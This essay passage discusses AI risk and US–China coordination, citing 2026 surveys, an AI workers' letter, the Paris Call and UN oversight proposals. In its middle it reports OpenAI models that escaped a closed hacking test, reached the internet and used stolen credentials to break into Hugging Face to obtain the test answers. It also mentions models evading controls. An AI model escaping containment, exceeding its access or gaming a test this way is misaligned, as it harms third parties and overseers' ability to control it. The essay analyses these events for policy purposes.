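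*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, presents nuclear winter as a better comparison for AI. This is the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. A nuclear winter would hurt the attacker even if nobody fired back, but the damage would spread through complicated systems, and scientists have long argued about how bad it would be. Much of the danger from AI may be similarly uncertain, which would make it harder for two governments to agree on how large it is.

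AI researchers disagree widely about the danger. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 of them, in which between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, though a survey can't settle who is right. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind say only that the risk isn't zero. Xi Jinping has mentioned losing control of AI in a speech, but outsiders can't easily tell how much weight he gives it.

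### What people believed in 2026

The clearest evidence that AI developers take the danger seriously is the letter "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed it by 29 July 2026, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories were especially worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. AI Frontiers reports that OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the same message.

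The letter followed an incident at OpenAI. Two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, were taking a test of hacking skill inside a closed environment. They found an unknown software flaw, reached the internet, and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were trying to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own models. OpenAI then deactivated the unreleased model.

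The signers asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. This fits the trust dilemma well, in which people want assurance about their rivals before they stop. But signing such a letter requires very little of a company, so it doesn't show that the company would give up a large training run.

The American public is also worried. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites a Pew survey from February 2026 in which 63 per cent said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent said too slowly. In a Yahoo News/YouGov poll from October 2025, 53 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity someday. According to Roussel and colleagues, 64 per cent of Americans in a 2025 poll wanted no superintelligence until developers could show it was safe. The Future of Life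 Institute, which ran that poll, campaigns for a ban and employs two of the paper's authors. Some of the opposition is about jobs rather than catastrophe, and American polls don't measure opinion in China.

Governments have moved more cautiously. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported in September that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's meeting. The meeting produced a dialogue and an incident channel but no limits on AI.

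On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories, which include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the agreement sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Without the two leading countries, the Paris Call can't restrain the race between them, though it may improve safety elsewhere.

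Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Four days before his call, President Trump had spoken against global AI rules in Shenzhen. The American government evidently doesn't yet think the danger is great enough to accept binding limits, and in the two-country model its estimate of the danger matters more than the estimates of any number of worried smaller states.

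### Would a serious incident unite states or speed up the race?

AI Frontiers expects a shock to create the political will for a slowdown. Rogue AI systems, mass unemployment or AI-assisted terrorism would cause turmoil everywhere, whichever country built the AI, so the United States and China might feel pressure to slow down at the same time.

Nuclear history offers some support. As Baker notes, Iraq's secret programme led governments to strengthen safeguards, although the new rules took six years. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, governments took only five months to adopt a convention requiring states to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours. Both events led to better inspection and warning, but neither made a nuclear power give up its weapons.

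An AI incident could also encourage a race, because it may reveal what a system can do as well as how badly its developers control it. The OpenAI models that escaped from their test also broke into another company's systems without human help, an ability that armed forces want. Governments might study such a case and decide that they need a better model of their own.

Much would depend on whom each government blamed. If an American system caused a disaster, Beijing might conclude that American companies were careless and that its own would do better. Beijing would then raise its estimate of the risk from an American project but not from a Chinese one, and finishing first would look safer than before. If the escaped system had attacked Chinese networks, Beijing might even think the attack was deliberate. The new incident channel could help by letting Washington explain quickly what had happened.

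A pause in only one country could also make things worse, because that country might take more risks once it fell behind, as people in the race experiment did.

Governments might be able to move closer to agreeing on the danger without waiting for a disaster. The atmosphere calculation was useful because any competent physicist could check it. American and Chinese scientists could look for the nearest equivalent in AI, such as an experiment in which models repeatedly evade their controls, and each run it on their own country's models. If both got the same result, neither government could easily attribute it to the other's carelessness or propaganda.
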